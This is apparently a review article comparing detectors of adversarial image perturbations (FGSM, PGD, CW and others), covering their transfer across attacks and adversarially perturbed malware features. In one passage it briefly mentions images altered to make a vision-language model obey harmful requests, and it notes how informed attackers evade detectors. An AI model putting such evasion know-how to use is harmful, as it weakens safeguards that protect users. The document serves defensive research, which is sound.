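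Corbino attacked SqueezeNet, a small ImageNet classifier, with a budget of 16/255. The clean picture shows peppers, and the network labelled it "bell pepper" with a confidence of 0.41. FGSM changed the label to "doormat". PGD took 20 steps of 2/255 without a random start and changed the label to "maraca" with a confidence close to 1. The table gives the ratio of T for each attacked picture to T for the clean one.

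| Order k | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.09 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 4.54 | 2.08 |
| 6 | 4.76 | 2.15 |
| 8 | 5.05 | 2.23 |

As a control, Corbino added a smooth wave that rose and fell twice across the picture and had the same maximum change of 16/255. The wave left T within 1% of its clean value. The score therefore responds to how fine the pattern is, so two perturbations with the same L∞ size can get very different scores.

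Corbino tested only one picture, so although both attacks raised its T, the results give no detection rate or false positive rate. A clean photograph of gravel might have a higher T than the attacked peppers. If so, a threshold high enough to let the gravel pass would also miss the attacked peppers. Finding out how often this happens would require the spread of T over a large collection of clean pictures.

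### Why PGD leaves a weaker trace

PGD made SqueezeNet nearly certain of a wrong label, yet it raised T less than half as much as FGSM did. Corbino explains that FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε, while PGD reaches its wrong label with a smaller perturbation. Some of PGD's steps cancel out, which leaves some pixels short of the full ε. SqueezeNet's high confidence comes from PGD fitting the perturbation to the network, which T doesn't measure.

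The published ratios allow a rough estimate of how much smaller PGD's changes were than FGSM's. At order 2, PGD raised T by 0.94 times its clean value and FGSM by 3.09 times, so PGD's increase was 30% of FGSM's, as it was at order 8. The increase grows with the square of the change, so if the two patterns were equally fine, PGD's typical change was about 55% (√0.30) of FGSM's, or about 9 grey levels compared with 16. PGD's pattern may also have been smoother, with neighbouring pixels moving together more often. Corbino does not report the L2 sizes needed to separate these two effects.

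Direct measurements from another paper make 55% look plausible. *Adversarial Examples Detection with Enhanced Image Difference Features* (Yin, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) measured perturbations made on ResNet-50 with the same budget for every attack. The average L2 size was 11.4 for FGSM, 8.5 for PGD and 4.5 for BIM, so PGD's perturbations were 74% of FGSM's size and BIM's were 39%. PGD's random start probably accounts for part of the difference between PGD and BIM, since it adds noise to every pixel before the first step.

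### The same detector with a smaller budget

The detector can catch FGSM more easily at a budget of 16/255 than at smaller budgets. At 2/255, each change is one-eighth as large, so FGSM's increase in T should be 1/64 as large.

| | ε = 16/255 (measured) | ε = 2/255 (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.09 to 5.05 | 1.05 to 1.06 |
| PGD | 1.94 to 2.23 | 1.01 to 1.02 |

The estimate is fairly reliable for FGSM, because FGSM uses the same gradient signs at every budget. It could be slightly off if pixel values are clipped or if the signs tend to follow the image's edges. The estimate for PGD is rougher, because PGD may produce a different pattern at a smaller budget.

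A 5% rise would be obvious next to the clean original, but a defender sees only one version of the picture, and clean photographs almost certainly differ from one another by far more than 5%. Yet FGSM can succeed without a larger perturbation, since Xu and colleagues' ImageNet examples used about 2/255. Corbino's detector would probably miss most of those examples, as feature squeezing did.

### Noise detectors on larger collections

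Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, tested whether CLIP, a general-purpose network, responds to adversarial noise. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, and it turns each picture or caption into a list of numbers called an embedding. As the attack budget grows, the embeddings of attacked pictures move away from those of clean pictures in a consistent direction. The paper's simplest detector measures how close a picture's embedding is to the end of that path.

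The AUROC values below are for Tiny-ImageNet. Every attack with a budget had 8/255.

| Attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.939 |
| PGD | 0.892 |
| BIM | 0.824 |
| DeepFool | 0.668 |
| CW | 0.663 |

FGSM was the easiest attack to detect, and the two minimum-distortion attacks, CW and DeepFool, were the hardest. Krakover and colleagues observe that some perturbations look like noise while others have more structure. CW and DeepFool tend to make changes along edges in the picture, where the existing fine detail helps hide them.

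A detector with an AUROC of 0.939 is good but would still miss many FGSM examples. If the scores of clean and attacked pictures each followed a bell curve of the same width, a threshold that gives 5% false positives would catch about 70% of FGSM examples, and one that gives 1% false positives would catch about 44%.

The full detector compares the picture's embedding with ten phrases, such as "An image with high-frequency noise". It combines the ten similarities into one score, with weights set from 200 clean pictures. Krakover and colleagues chose several phrases because attacks shift the embedding in different ways, so a phrase that works for one attack may work poorly for another. The detector takes 0.009 seconds per picture and doesn't use the classifier under attack.

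FGSM is harder to catch for some detectors that examine pixels. Yin and colleagues compared their own method with several earlier ones on CIFAR-10. The table gives detection accuracy, the share of clean and attacked pictures that the detector sorts correctly.

| What the detector uses | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions before and after noise removal | 83.2% | 59.2% | 57.2% | 57.8% |
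| Differences between adjacent pixels | 61.4% | 66.4% | 69.3% | 67.5% |
| Cosine and wavelet transforms | 93.4% | 93.6% | 73.2% | 74.4% |
| Yin and colleagues' method | 97.5% | 97.7% | 96.8% | 94.3% |

The detector based on adjacent pixels caught FGSM less well than any other attack, although it should suit FGSM perfectly. FGSM was by far the easiest attack to catch for the detector that compares predictions, even though that detector works much as feature squeezing does. The budget may explain this second result. Yin and colleagues list ε = 0.3 for FGSM and PGD, which is about 76 grey levels and plainly visible on a colour picture. A filter strong enough to deal with so much noise may change the prediction even when a mild one would not.

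### Detectors that learn from examples

Designers can also train a detector to recognize adversarial noise. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces each picture to 51 numbers. Thirty-nine describe brightness gradients, including how many edges run in each direction. Nine describe how much of the picture's detail is coarse and how much is fine, two describe edges and texture, and one measures how far the picture is from a set of normal ones. A small classifier then uses these numbers to classify the picture as adversarial or normal.

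Yang and colleagues tried three classifiers: a support vector machine (SVM), a small neural network, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They used 6,000 pictures per attack, half of them clean. The accuracies below are for detectors trained and tested on the same attack.

| Classifier | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 97.80% | 98.10% | 98.40% |
| Neural network | 99.60% | 99.40% | 99.50% |
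| XGBoost | 99.75% | 99.85% | 99.70% |

FGSM is easy for these detectors, but no easier than PGD or CW. Training probably explains the contrast with the CLIP detector, since a detector trained on thousands of CW examples can learn to detect much fainter signs. It can also learn accidental differences between the clean and attacked pictures, such as how they were resized or saved. Near-perfect accuracy on an attack that barely changes the picture is therefore a reason to check how both sets were prepared.

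Detection with the 51 numbers still depends on the size of the perturbation. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues tested pictures altered to make a vision-language model obey a harmful request. Accuracy was 86.82% when the perturbation limit was 16/255, 92.41% when it was 32/255 and 98.20% when there was no limit.

Measuring a chip's power use can also make FGSM easy to catch. In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak (2026) record how much power a small chip draws while it runs a classifier, and compare the recording with those from clean inputs for the predicted class. The detector caught 99.984% of FGSM, PGD and CW examples combined, missing 40, and raised no false alarms. All three attacks disturbed the network's last layer enough to change its power use, so here too detection did not rely on a weakness specific to FGSM.

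### Training on one attack and testing on another

A defender rarely knows which attack to expect, so a learned detector is more useful if it also catches attacks it wasn't trained on. FeatureLens detectors trained on an iterative attack also detected FGSM well. The SVM's accuracy on FGSM was 97.85% when trained on PGD and 98.25% when trained on CW, both slightly higher than when it was trained on FGSM itself. The published averages imply that the PGD-trained neural network and XGBoost detectors scored about 97% and 99% on FGSM.

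Results in the reverse direction depend on the classifier. Yang and colleagues averaged each detector's accuracy over three unseen attacks and a mixed test set that also contained the training attack.

| Classifier | Trained on FGSM | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 97.58% | 97.29% |
| Neural network | 93.15% | 95.18% |
| XGBoost | 92.43% | 94.72% |

The FGSM-trained SVM generalised well. Its four results had a standard deviation of only 0.35 percentage points, so none, including the PGD result, can have been much below 97%. XGBoost was the most accurate classifier on FGSM when trained on it, but had the lowest average on other tests.

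Much of XGBoost's drop in performance seems to come from its threshold. Its average AUROC after training on FGSM was 0.994, so it still gave nearly all adversarial images higher scores than clean ones. The threshold that suited FGSM was too high for some of the other attacks.

An older experiment shows an extreme case of the same effect. Sterneck, Moitra and Panda (2021), in *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks*, attached a small detector to one of a classifier's inner layers. When trained on weak PGD examples, the detector had an AUROC of 1.0 and an accuracy of 99.8% on FGSM at all four budgets tested. When trained on FGSM, it had an AUROC of 0.999 on the weak PGD examples but an accuracy of 50.4%, about the same as guessing.

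The FGSM-trained detector gave almost every weak PGD example a score below 0.5, its threshold for calling a picture adversarial. It gave clean pictures even lower scores, mostly below 0.001. Sterneck and colleagues calculated that a threshold of 0.001 would have caught more than 99% of those PGD examples. But a defender who had never seen PGD examples would have had no reason to choose that threshold unless they set it using only the scores of clean pictures.

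Sterneck and colleagues concluded that detectors trained on weak attacks recognise strong ones, but that those trained on strong attacks often miss weak ones. Their test doesn't show whether the number of steps matters, because the attacks also differed in budget. The FGSM training examples had 24 times the budget of the weak PGD examples. When they trained on PGD instead, every FGSM test used a larger budget than the training examples did.

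Yin and colleagues compared one-step and iterative attacks at equal perturbation budgets on ImageNet. Their detector increases contrast within small areas of the image, filters out coarse detail, and passes the result to a neural network. The table gives the accuracy of detectors trained on one attack and tested on the other, with both attacks made on the same classifier.

| Attacked classifier | Trained on FGSM, tested on BIM | Trained on BIM, tested on FGSM |
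|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62.4% | 96.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.6% | 93.8% |
| VGG19 | 99.0% | 94.3% |

On the two ResNets, detectors trained on BIM caught FGSM much better than detectors trained on FGSM caught BIM. According to Yin and colleagues, this is because a detector trained on FGSM's large perturbations learns to associate attacks with a lot of noise, so it misses BIM's small ones.

The VGG19 results are a problem for that explanation. FGSM's perturbations were also about 2.6 times as large as BIM's on that model, but the FGSM-trained detector caught BIM almost perfectly, so the pattern of the noise must matter as well as its amount. Training a detector on one iterative attack also doesn't guarantee that it will catch another. On ResNet-50, the PGD-trained detector had an accuracy of 99.4% on FGSM but only 53.8% on BIM.

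Recent detectors often transfer better. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 99.80% on other gradient-based attacks after training on FGSM, and 99.74% on FGSM after training on BIM. But most of the eight attacks in that test are closely related to FGSM. The FGSM-trained detector's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, fell to 84.39% on TIPIM, the attack least similar to FGSM. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, a detector trained on both FGSM and PGD caught every CW example in the test and had an overall accuracy of 97.5%.

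Defenders can generate FGSM training examples with little computation, but training a detector on them alone is risky. Adding examples from iterative attacks with small perturbation budgets takes more computation, but it covers the faint perturbations that an FGSM-trained detector is most likely to miss.

### A test on malware

Attackers can also perturb inputs other than pictures. Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, attacked a program that classifies Windows files as harmless or malicious. It receives 30 numbers describing each file, such as its size and how many functions it imports. The researchers rescaled these numbers so that each had a standard deviation of 1, so a budget of 0.15 allows a change of 0.15 standard deviations.

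Alevcan and colleagues attacked a random forest, a group of decision trees that vote. A random forest has no useful gradient, so they trained a neural network to imitate its answers, attacked that network, and tested the altered inputs on the forest. At ε = 0.15, FGSM lowered the forest's accuracy from 0.882 to 0.471, while ten-step PGD lowered it to 0.563. FGSM lowered accuracy more than PGD at all eight values of ε, from 0.01 to 0.20.

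Alevcan and colleagues argue that PGD fitted its perturbations too closely to the imitation network. PGD's perturbations were also about 21% smaller on average, which could have made them weaker, but size alone doesn't explain FGSM's advantage. PGD's changes at ε = 0.20 were about as large, by L2 size, as FGSM's at 0.15, yet the forest misclassified 45.2% of the PGD inputs, compared with 52.9% of the FGSM inputs.

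The result may hold only for this pair of models, because a forest's decision boundary has a very different shape from a neural network's. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with ImageNet networks, five-step BIM usually transferred better than FGSM.

FGSM transferred better than PGD but was no harder to detect. An anomaly detector trained only on harmless files flagged 22.72% of the inputs altered by each attack, compared with 34.06% of the unaltered inputs, so both attacks made files look more normal. The 34.06% isn't a false positive rate, because about half of the unaltered files were malware, which a useful detector should flag.

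It is surprising that two perturbations of different sizes had identical success rates, and the paper does not explain why. The experiment also changed the 30 numbers directly, without producing working files that matched the changed numbers. An attacker who must keep the malware working has fewer options, so the success rates are best read as upper limits.

### Informed attackers

Nearly all the detection results above are for attackers who targeted only the classifier. *GraphRectify* reports results for attackers who knew about the detector too, and these don't fit the idea that FGSM is easy to catch. Its detector, trained on PGD examples, had an AUROC of 0.836 for FGSM, compared with 0.874 for PGD and 0.885 for an attack similar to CW.

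Detectors that pass tests against attackers who don't know about them have often failed against attackers who do, so a high detection rate for FGSM is weak evidence of security. An attacker who expects a noise detector can switch to another attack or use FGSM with a smaller ε.
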